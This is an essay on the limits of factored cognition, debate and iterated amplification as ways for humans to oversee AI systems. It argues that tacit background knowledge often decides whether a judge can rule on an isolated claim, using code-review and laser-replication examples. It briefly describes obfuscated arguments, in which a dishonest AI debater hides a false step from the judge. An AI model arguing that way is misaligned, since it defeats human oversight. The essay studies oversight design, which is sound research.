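# Tacit Background Knowledge and the Judging of Isolated Claims

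## What is a human checker asked to judge when an argument is split into single claims?

Factored cognition means splitting a large piece of thinking into many small tasks, where each worker sees little of the rest. Its best-known uses are proposals for overseeing AI systems. These systems now produce work, from research papers to large software changes, that the people responsible for it cannot check directly because there is too much of it or it is too hard. A person who cannot judge whether the whole is right may still be able to judge one small piece. *Factored Cognition*, the project page of Ought, a research organisation that tested the idea with human participants, describes the pieces as "small and mostly context-free contributions".

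Debate and iterated amplification are two training methods that build on this hope. In both, someone keeps breaking a hard question into smaller parts until they reach claims short enough for a person, called the judge, to rule on directly. These are called leaf claims because they sit at the tips of the branches when the breakdown is drawn as a tree. Context here means any information outside the text of a claim that would change a competent person's verdict on it.

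### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, then picks a winner under an instruction such as "the agent who said the most useful true thing wins". One agent's gain is the other's loss, and each is trained to win as often as it can. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

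They illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches, temperatures and the month of the year. An agent that suddenly switches to Hawaii loses. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, but a single path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest of the tree.

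A debate ends when the losing agent no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns, not when the judge feels able to decide. On hearing "Bali", the judge may think the matter settled, having forgotten about passports. On hearing about the passport, the judge may think it settled the other way, never having heard of the expedited service. So Irving and colleagues gave the opponent the job of noticing what the judge is missing, rather than assuming that the judge could do it.

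A claim about prime numbers can be split until the judge has only one number to test. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, so Bob names it and she splits that half again. After about thirty rounds, a range of a billion numbers has shrunk to one, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Apart from this test, the judge only adds and subtracts. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with a judge limited to fast computations, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time). They offered this as an analogy and left open whether human judges are good enough.

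### Iterated amplification

The second method, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), has no opponents. It starts with a human expert and a model that at first answers at random. The expert receives a question, writes a subquestion that would help answer it, and gets the model's answer. After repeating this a fixed number of times, the expert answers the original question. The model then trains on the pairs of original question and final answer, so that it learns to produce directly the answers the expert produced with help. A further model learns to imitate the expert's subquestions and final answers, which saves human time.

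At first the model's help is useless, so the expert can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those simple answers. The expert can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, the model copies those answers too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the result approximates a very large team of copies of the expert. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, which involves asking which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong. The question of usefulness breaks down into questions about routes, groups of riders, delays and forecasts of demand, and the question of cost breaks down into questions about which projects are comparable and what they cost.

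Leaf claims are the answers that the expert gives unaided. When a question concerns a document too long for anyone to read, Christiano and colleagues hope that the expert can keep dividing the question "until arriving at questions that depend on only isolated facts". Their experiments did not test this, because they used five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program in place of the expert. Whenever the program reached a basic question, such as whether one point links to another, it was given the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues say that such experiments give no evidence about whether humans can break down interesting real tasks. The experiments also give no evidence about whether humans judge leaf claims correctly, since no human judged any.

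### The factored cognition hypothesis

Each method needs an assumption about which questions will yield to this treatment, and the two assumptions differ.

In its debate form, the factored cognition hypothesis states that for every question in scope there is a tree of explanations for the correct answer whose leaves the judge can all verify. An explanation of a statement *s* is a list of other statements together with the claim that they jointly imply *s*. Let *d(s)* be the difficulty of *s* for a particular judge, on a scale where 1 is the most that this judge can handle. A capable opponent will steer towards the hardest leaf, and an honest debater will therefore choose the tree whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible. The hypothesis then reads:

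min over trees *T* of ( max over leaves *s* of *T* of *d(s)* ) ≤ 1

One can also define the hypothesis from the bottom up. Let D₀ be the set of statements that the judge can verify directly. Let D₁ add every statement that can be explained using only statements in D₀, let D₂ extend D₁ in the same way, and so on. The hypothesis holds if the correct answer to every question in scope is in one of these sets. Every later set depends on D₀, and "verify" is meant strictly, so a judge who is 80 per cent confident in a statement has not verified it.

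Ought introduces the amplification form through a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who each have fifteen minutes and 100 copies of their own, and so on down. The hypothesis is that this arrangement returns the correct answer to every question in scope. People need to do more here than in a debate because they must find a good breakdown themselves, whereas in a debate it is enough that one exists and that a strong debater can produce it. Both forms end with a person answering a short question without helpers.

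### A claim about an empty list

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. One AI system, the author, writes a large change to a program, and another, the reviewer, looks for faults in it. The reviewer alleges that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces through the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. At that point a human can look up the version. They conclude that the judge has to understand only "a specific, narrow claim about one piece of the code".

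A claim about a version number is easy to judge, because the number is in a file and everyone who knows where to look reads the same answer. Suppose the dispute had instead narrowed to the claim "this function never receives an empty list", where the function computes an average response time and would crash on an empty list because it would divide by zero. The claim is short and a first-year student knows every word in it, but a judge who has only the claim and the function's own few lines cannot tell whether it is true.

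By contrast, someone who has maintained the program for years knows which other parts of it call the function. One is a nightly report that assembles the function's name while running, so a text search misses it. She also knows that the list passes through a filter that removes test accounts before it reaches the function, and she remembers a new customer whose only accounts on the first day were test accounts, which would have left the list empty. She knows that "never" in her team's comments means never on the live system, and that the automated tests routinely pass in empty lists. She may also feel uneasy about one of the callers before she can point to anything wrong with it.

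Splitting the claim further does not remove this problem. The claim divides naturally into one claim for each caller ("the first caller never passes an empty list", "the second caller never does", and so on) and a final claim that "these are all the callers". The nightly report makes that final claim false, but a stranger would have no reason to suspect this from its wording. The formal account in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires that a human can easily verify whether the answers to the parts would settle the whole. Here that means knowing that the list of callers is complete, so the checker needs background knowledge to judge how the parts combine as well as to judge each part.

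### Three positions for the judge

In debate and factored cognition, "the judge" can refer to at least three roles, which differ mostly in how much context the person gets. People discussing these methods tend to use the term as if there were only one role.

A whole-transcript judge, as in the original design of Irving and colleagues, reads everything the debaters wrote. If the underlying material is too large to show, the debaters may reveal small parts of it. The human debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) worked this way. Their judges had limited access to a source text and relied on free-form argument and quotations from it. A whole-transcript judge receives any context that either side thought worth mentioning. In the dispute about the empty list, an opponent who knew of the nightly report would mention it. The method is limited by the length of the transcript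 and by how much of it the judge can keep in mind. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. The theoretical result still holds under this restriction, but they expected that real people judging this way might be weaker or make more mistakes.

A last-claim judge rules only on the point where the argument ended up. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that her conclusion hangs too delicately on single sub-claims, in which case she loses, or he may select one for the next round by a weighted random draw. After a fixed number of rounds a human evaluates whichever sub-claim is left, and Alice wins if the verdict matches hers. Prover-estimator debate also keeps human judgement for the final round, but there Bob attaches probabilities to the sub-claims and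 Alice picks one on which she thinks he is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it against obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a question so that one part must be false and neither side can find out which. (Alice asserts of a huge number, range by range, that it has no factor there. A quick test proves that it has a factor somewhere, and nobody can locate it.)

A judge who rules only on the last claim in an argument may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation laid out as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value at every gate, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that gate against its two inputs. The judge reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. But a logic gate is ideal as a last claim, because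 its correctness depends only on two inputs and a rule that all parties know. For a claim about code, the judge has only the text of the claim and what they already know. The formal models represent the judge as a function from strings to verdicts, so the same text always gets the same answer. In Li and colleagues' version, the string may be as long as the original question, which leaves room for context, but someone has to write that context into it.

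The word "never" causes a separate problem for this design. If forty places in a program call the function, the claim about empty lists is true only if forty smaller claims are all true. If exactly one is false, a random pick finds it one time in forty. Li and colleagues use a different kind of example, a claim that most published papers support some assumption. If Alice reports that two thirds support it when the majority is in fact against it, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, and a random pick from her two thirds exposes one at least a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues regard the restriction to such robust arguments as natural wherever fuzzy human judgement is involved. But many ordinary claims about safety or correctness are like the one about empty lists, where a single false part makes the whole claim false.

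A human checker judges one step of an argument without seeing the rest. Ought (2020) had experts read a film review and build a small tree of claims about it, supported by some quotations and opposed by others. Each step then went to participants who saw only a claim, its immediate support and perhaps a rebuttal, and who estimated how likely the claim was on that basis. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, though they disagreed widely. The human in iterated amplification similarly sees only one question and a few subanswers. Ought's experiment had less protection against a bad verdict than a recursive debate, where debaters who know the whole case influence which claim the judge sees. In the experiment, participants who lacked that knowledge judged every step, and one step judged invalid was enough for the whole tree to fail.

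Evidence about one of these judges does not carry over to another. If people reach good verdicts after reading whole debates, the debaters may have supplied background that an isolated claim lacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well people judge leaf claims alone. And when a single-step judge fails, a debate about the same claim might still have succeeded.

### The step that nobody splits

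Both methods end with one person judging a claim. Neither breaks that judgement into parts, and doing so would only move the problem, because the person would then have to judge the parts. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a box that takes in a claim and returns a verdict. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate did this. They also prove that no protocol that can only query the oracle will do substantially better than theirs, and they infer that further progress requires looking inside it. They find this implausible for human judgement, because someone would have to read the code that produces the verdicts.

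*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that under the oracle model the judge cannot be wrong, because the judge's verdicts define what is correct. That may be tolerable for questions of taste or value, but it is a poor fit for the empty list, where the correct answer is a matter of fact and does not depend on the judge's verdict. The paper's own analysis allows for human error, so its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be measured for each application by observing people judge, because they cannot be derived from the protocol.

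Irving and colleagues raised part of this problem in 2018, when they asked whether a judge could check an inference full of unfamiliar words. Their example came from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics: forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, therefore the free functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. By contrast, the sentence about the empty list uses familiar words, but whether it is true depends on facts elsewhere. Irving and colleagues also thought it would be hard to hold debates about arguments that depend on concepts people use all the time but cannot formalise.

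How often does a sound verdict on a leaf claim depend on expertise, intuition or a grasp of the whole that nobody has written down, and could somebody write it down? The maintainer has two kinds of advantage over the stranger, and they call for different remedies. Much of her advantage is context that is simply long. The callers are all in the program's files, and the judge lacks them only because reading everything would take days, so a debater can fetch the relevant line or someone can add it to the claim. The episode with the new customer can be handled the same way once the maintainer writes it down. Her unease about one caller may be different. If she can give reasons for it when pressed, it was only unwritten. But if she cannot, and her unease is still right more often than chance, the judge will not get it from a longer transcript or a fuller claim, and who judges matters more than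 what the judge reads.

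## What is tacit knowledge, and which kinds of it can be written down?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting or judging but has not stated and perhaps could not state. The maintainer who feels uneasy about one caller, and cannot yet say why, may have knowledge of this kind. Philosophers and sociologists have disagreed since the 1940s about how much of their tacit knowledge people could put into words if they tried.

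### What we attend to and what we rely on

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher who summed up his view by saying that we can know more than we can tell. He modelled tacit knowledge on perception. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) asks the reader to move a finger back and forth while looking at it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper. The finger seems to swell as it comes closer. Without the paper, it seems to stay the same size, because the viewer also sees its surroundings without looking directly at them. Polanyi calls the viewer's awareness of the finger focal and the awareness of its surroundings subsidiary. The viewer cannot directly experience some subsidiary clues, such as the contraction of the eye muscles.

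Polanyi thought that in all tacit knowing, a person attends from the things she relies on to whatever they jointly mean. Someone who uses a stick to feel his way in the dark at first notices jerks against his palm. With practice he feels the tip touching an object and stops noticing the jerks. Turning one's attention back to the things one relies on can undo this. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers, for example, may find that he can't play. Polanyi had already concluded in a 1962 paper that we can tell what we attend to, but are unsure or entirely ignorant of things that we know only by relying on them.

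On this account, whether someone can describe a clue often depends on how she is using it at the time. Anyone who looks at the surroundings of the finger can easily describe them. An expert who goes back over a case may therefore be able to recover some of what she relied on, although she may lose sight of what a clue meant while she examines it. Polanyi was more pessimistic about trained perception. Medical students struggle for weeks to make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and university students learn to identify rocks and plants in practical classes. He held that neither words nor pictures can convey this knowledge, and that pupils have to discover it by their own effort and cannot tell it to others afterwards either.

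The experiment that Polanyi cites supports a weaker claim. Lazarus and McCleary (1949) briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify them when questioned. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.) So the subjects knew something they could not tell, but the experimenters, who had chosen the syllables, could have written it all down. Similarly, if an expert cannot say what her verdicts depend on, someone else who studies the verdicts may still be able to.

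Polanyi's best-known example is the bicycle. To correct a tilt, the cyclist steers a curve towards the side on which he is falling, and Polanyi gives the radius *r* of that curve in terms of the speed *v* and the angle of imbalance *α*:

r ∝ v²/α

Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by memorising this rule, because riding takes trained reflexes. But someone who has never ridden can use it to check, with only arithmetic, the claim that doubling the speed at the same tilt makes the required radius four times as large. Most of the famous examples of tacit knowledge are skills such as swimming, cycling and driving. They apply to judging claims only where the judge has to use a similar skill, such as seeing a shape in an X-ray.

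### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, yet he may still play stupidly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it or may not see how to apply it. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing that certain things are true.

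Ryle supported this with a regress argument. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition about how to do it. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. To do it intelligently, the person would first have to consider another proposition, and before that another, so nobody could begin. Some intelligent actions must therefore happen without the person first considering a proposition.

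Unlike Polanyi, Ryle did not think that know-how is beyond words. He wrote that we can always, in principle if not in practice, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. The clever chess player in his example can easily state his maxims, but stating them does not give the other player the ability. Ryle also counted judging as a performance, which people can carry out judiciously or not. On his view, someone who rules on a leaf claim is exercising know-how even though they answer only "true" or "false".

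Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, one version of Ryle's regress needs the premise that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it. Stanley and Williamson accept this only for intentional actions, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how but a clumsy person who trips does not. People often contemplate a proposition without intending to, as when a driver brakes at a red light. Contemplating it then requires no know-how, and the regress stops. The regress argument also assumes that using a piece of knowledge requires contemplating it. Carl Ginet had objected in 1975 that people turn a doorknob and push without formulating any proposition about doors.

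For Stanley and Williamson, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that an instructor could point to a swimmer and tell a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and the learner could correctly believe this but still drown if thrown in. Stanley and Williamson answer that she must know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation". Roughly, she must represent the way of swimming in a form that can guide her own movements. Critics found the phrase obscure, or suspected that it is know-how under another name. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) saw no reason to take the proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese, who defends it, compares a practical mode of presentation to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can already carry out.

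The dispute over the nature of know-how is still open, but it matters less for written claims than one might expect. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that the swimmer knows a truth, writing "that is a way to swim" on a card doesn't help anyone learn to swim. Pavese's comparison with computer programs suggests why. A program runs only on a machine that can perform its basic operations, and a written explanation similarly works only for a reader who can already take its smallest steps. Either way, the writer of a claim has to find out which steps the person judging it can already take.

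### Instructions for following instructions

Ryle's paper also retells a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. In Ryle's version, a pupil understands the premises of an argument and understands its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher offers him an extra premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it, recites it along with the others, and still doesn't see. Writing P for the premises and C for the conclusion, his list grows like this:

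1. P
2. If P, then C
3. If P, and if (2) is true, then C
4. If P, and if (2) and (3) are true, then C

Adding more lines will not get the pupil to the conclusion, C. Ryle argued that the teacher was treating knowledge of a rule of inference as knowledge of one more fact, when it is an ability to move from some facts to others.

Ludwig Wittgenstein posed a similar problem about rules in general in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he was going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil might apply that explanation in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in how they follow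 the rule. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of assembly instructions, which presuppose that the reader knows what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. Instructions for applying those instructions would presuppose something else.

Polanyi concluded, "A wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." If he is right, no claim can contain everything a person needs to check it, however much its author adds. This limit applies to the claim that a function never receives an empty list, and also to the claim that 7 is a prime number. To check that 7 is prime, a reader needs an unwritten grasp of how to divide and what to count as a remainder, yet most adults can do it in seconds. Because the limit applies to all claims, it cannot explain why a stranger finds some easy to judge and others impossible, and we cannot use it to estimate how often a judge will fail.

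The two claims differ in whether the reader already has the knowledge that the writer takes for granted. Readers who have it can check one another's written claims without stating it, as mathematicians do with proofs. Likewise, the reader in Irving and colleagues' example has never heard of a functor, but she can follow the inference about functors because she already knows how to reason with "unique".

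The regress matters at one point in debate and factored cognition, where the judge has to confirm that the parts settle the whole. Suppose a judge accepts that none of the listed callers passes an empty list and that no callers are missing, but doesn't see that the function therefore never receives an empty list. A debater cannot help this judge by adding a premise. Someone would have to teach the judge to reason or choose a different judge. One reply to Carroll, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Stanley, is that a pupil who fails in this way does not really understand the word "if".

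A judge who lacks the relevant grasp without anyone noticing, himself included, is more dangerous than a judge that slow, who would be easy to spot. Wittgenstein's pupil agrees with his teacher on hundreds of numbers before they disagree, and a test on any of those numbers would not have revealed the difference. In the code example, a stranger who reads "never" may count the automated tests, which the maintainer's team does not. Sloman, Patterson and Barbey (2021), in *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge*, review evidence that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, what concepts mean, and how well they could justify an argument. They think the best explanation is that people confuse what others know with what they know themselves. So a judge's sense that he has understood a claim is weak evidence that he has.

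### The TEA laser

The regress argument rests on reasoning alone. For evidence of what written sources leave out in practice, writers on tacit knowledge often cite *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974). Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure (TEA) CO₂ laser. Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this problem in early 1968 but kept the work secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

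In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge, since its laser either worked or did not. Many papers were available by then, with about thirteen new ones a quarter citing the original article. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

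Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers that Collins mapped involved a person moving temporarily to another laboratory. The source was always someone who had built the laser. Respondents described two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

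Secrecy was part of the explanation. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough to enable anyone else to do it. Some scientists who felt in competition with their visitors answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask left without the information they needed.

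In other cases the source did not know what mattered. One laser's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant, and a scientist from Origin spotted this only because of his previous experience. For another model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000, by Collins's estimate. Meanwhile another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

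Collins concluded that all knowledge, however pure, consists partly of tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle". In his view, someone who passed on the skill of building the laser was part of a small scientific culture, not just a carrier of packages of information. His observations establish less than that. "Check the inductance of the transformer" and "the electrode shape need not be exact" are short sentences that anyone could have written down once somebody knew they mattered.

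Collins mentions a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was attempting to build a laser from it, but had first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Collins also allowed that a laboratory might one day succeed from print alone, and he admitted that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his thesis. The study is good evidence that experts leave out decisive facts without realising it, but much weaker evidence that anything they left out was impossible to state.

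Building a laser is also a different task from judging a claim, though one of Collins's cases involves something close to judging a claim. A British group outside his sample built a laser that was, as far as its members could see, an exact copy of one that worked elsewhere. Their copy failed, they could not explain why, and they gave up. In effect, they had wrongly accepted the claim "this device matches that one in every respect that matters", as a stranger might wrongly accept "these are all the callers".

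A later study, Collins's (2001) *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, examines Russian scientists' published measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a number that expresses how slowly a vibrating body loses its energy. Western laboratories tried for years to repeat the measurements and succeeded only in the summer of 1999, some twenty years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to the failure to pass on the tacit knowledge of how to make the measurements. Checking even a single number can therefore require a skill that the text does not supply, and a reader without that skill can only decide whether to trust the people who have it.

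### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what prevents people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we cannot say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules for using a language, and individuals get it by taking part. Cycling in traffic requires collective knowledge as well as somatic, because it depends on what other road users in that place expect. Collins thought that Polanyi had "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls the relational kind the key to separating the three.

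Most of the knowledge that the laser builders lacked, including the secrets, was relational. Lynch notes in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that Collins considers such knowledge tacit only in relation to specific circumstances and relationships, and finds it less interesting in theory than the collective kind. It is probably the most interesting of the three kinds for checking claims, because a longer text can supply it. Knowing that the nightly report calls the function is relational knowledge, and so is knowing that the new customer has only test accounts. The maintainer would mention both facts if she realised that the reader did not know them, but, as with the transformer, she may not realise it.

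Somatic knowledge involves the brain as well as the muscles, so a trained eye for X-rays belongs here, and perhaps the maintainer's unease does too. *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action* (Ivy 2023) describes an experiment in which professional cricket batsmen outperformed novices even with as little as 80 milliseconds to react to the ball. Ivy points out that this is too short for conscious thought, but that the batsmen's adjustments were still sensitive to what they knew about hitting well. Collins believes that science could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit by describing what goes on in the body. Still, reading a complete description of a batsman's visual system would not make a novice better at seeing where the ball was going.

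In such a case, someone making a claim can still report the expert's verdict and track record. Suppose the text says that an engineer with nine years on the program distrusts this caller, and that she was right in fourteen of twenty earlier cases where she felt this way. The judge still can't see what she sees, but now has a reason to take her distrust seriously. Such a record requires earlier cases in which somebody eventually learned the truth, and for many questions there are none.

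Collective knowledge can seem the easiest kind to borrow. Taber, reviewing the 2010 book, reports that Collins regards individuals as parasites on knowledge located in society. Sloman and colleagues describe the same dependence with an example from chemistry. A speaker who says that zirconium comes after yttrium in the periodic table may have forgotten what zirconium is, but the sentence is true and has an exact meaning because chemists have fixed that meaning. A judge can rely on chemists in the same way, provided he knows that the question is one for chemists.

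People can also write down single conventions, such as what the maintainer's team means by "never", but writing down all of them is much harder. In 1974 Collins tried to list what a pupil must know about the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same in chalk, in print or spoken aloud, and on any day of the week. But it may stand for different numbers in different equations, and a capital *X* is sometimes a separate symbol. As the list grows, it comes to resemble a list of every past use of *x*, and even then it cannot guide the next use. People learn the rest by joining in. Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is more like learning a language or culture than like passing on information, and his later work asks how much an outsider can learn by talk alone.

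### Doubts about codification and sharing

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that scholars had come to use the word "tacit" far too freely. They treated writing knowledge down as an investment. Someone has to develop a vocabulary, produce the text and teach readers to use it, and no one does this when few people need the knowledge or it changes quickly. They also described a "displaced codebook", a manual that the members of a group once learned from and now know so well that they no longer open it. A visitor may think such a group works by tacit knowledge alone.

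The laser study fits this account quite well. In 1971 the technique was new, few laboratories wanted it, and competitors had reasons to keep quiet. However, two Canadian firms that had bought patent rights received engineers' drawings from the laboratories that held them. The firms also received continuing consultancy, so even paying customers apparently needed people they could ask.

Even when tacit knowledge can be written down, the effort required varies widely. The maintainer might take longer to set out every caller, filter and customer that bears on the empty list than to judge the claim herself. If the missing knowledge was too much work to write down, someone judging the claim today is no better off than if it were impossible to write down. The difference matters only when the amount of work changes, as it may when AI debaters can search the files with little effort.

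Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, doubts that tacit knowledge is shared. He argued in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) that nobody has explained how the same hidden thing could get from one person's head into another's. A teacher and a pupil can compare only what they do and say, and they may act alike out of different habits built up from different histories. In *Tacit Knowledge: Between Habit and Presupposition* (2014), Turner discusses Collins's account, which Collins says is for the "ontologically bashful". Turner takes this to mean readers who want to avoid the idea of a collective consciousness, made famous by the sociologist Émile Durkheim.

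If Turner is right, it is risky to assume that two judges understand a term the same way because they have always agreed. They may have ruled alike on two hundred familiar claims for different reasons and then disagree on an unusual one, as Wittgenstein's teacher and pupil did over how to continue a number series past 1000. They can still check claims, and the difference may never matter for familiar ones, but anyone who relies on their agreement should test it on unusual cases as well as typical ones.

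The table below subdivides Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge by what an author could do about each, and adds the ability at issue in the rule regress.

| Kind | Why it is unwritten | What the claim's author would have to add | Could adding it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational: held back | The holder gains by keeping it, or answers only the questions that people ask | The missing fact | Yes, if someone who knows the fact has a reason to disclose it, as an opponent in a debate may |
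| Relational: unnoticed | The holder does not realise that it matters or that the reader lacks it | The missing fact, once someone has noticed it | Yes for each fact, but the author cannot be sure that none is left |
| Relational: too costly | Few people need it, or it would take too long to set out | The part that bears on this claim | Yes, if someone can pick out that part and the judge has time to read it |
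| Somatic | The holder relies on clues that she cannot identify | Her verdict and her record in similar cases, or a rule that others have worked out from her verdicts | In part: the judge gains a reason to trust her but not her ability |
| Collective: a single convention | Members of the group take it for granted | A sentence that states the convention | Usually, if the author thinks of it |
| Collective: a sense of how to apply terms to new cases | People acquire it by taking part, and a list of uses has no natural end | More and more examples | Not fully; a judge from the community is the better remedy |
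| The ability to apply a rule or draw an inference | Any statement of it needs the same ability to apply it | Nothing that would help | No, but most judges already have it |

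## Can a claim be judged alone once its context is written into it?

If a judge lacks the context for a claim, we can write it into the claim. "This function never receives an empty list" would become a paragraph that names the program, lists the callers, explains the filter and mentions the new customer. Researchers building automatic fact-checkers have rewritten sentences this way for years, and their results give some idea of how often it is necessary and when it fails. Philosophers of science argued earlier that no amount of rewriting is certain to be enough, because nobody can say in advance which facts bear on a claim.

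### Testing hypotheses in groups

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment can test a single hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction O from a hypothesis H, a physicist also needs assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ, for example that the instruments work as expected and that nothing else disturbs the result. If the prediction fails, logic tells the physicist only this:

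H, A₁, …, Aₙ together imply O. O is false. So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury was not moving as predicted either, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look for Neptune, again proposed a hidden planet. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the discrepancy. So the claim "the orbit of Uranus counts against Newton's theory" was false, while the same claim about Mercury was true, even though both came with the same kind of evidence.

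Duhem held that logic leaves physicists free to choose which assumption to give up, and that "good sense" guides their choice. He did not think good sense could be reduced to rules. His argument therefore makes something like tacit knowledge part of interpreting any experiment.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument beyond physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that our statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Anyone can hold on to any statement by changing enough of the others. Quine softened this in 1975, writing that fairly modest groups of statements are enough to yield a prediction. Whether a leaf claim can be judged with its context written in depends on the size of that group, because a judge can be shown five sentences but not everything the maintainer knows about her program.

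Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, applied the argument to individual minds in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that some mental systems use only a narrow range of information. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system has no access to what the viewer knows. Fodor thought that forming beliefs is different, because any fact may turn out to bear on any other, and because the support for one belief depends on properties of the whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity. A judge who may use only the text of a claim is restricted like the visual system, but on Fodor's account, deciding whether to believe the claim may require anything the judge knows.

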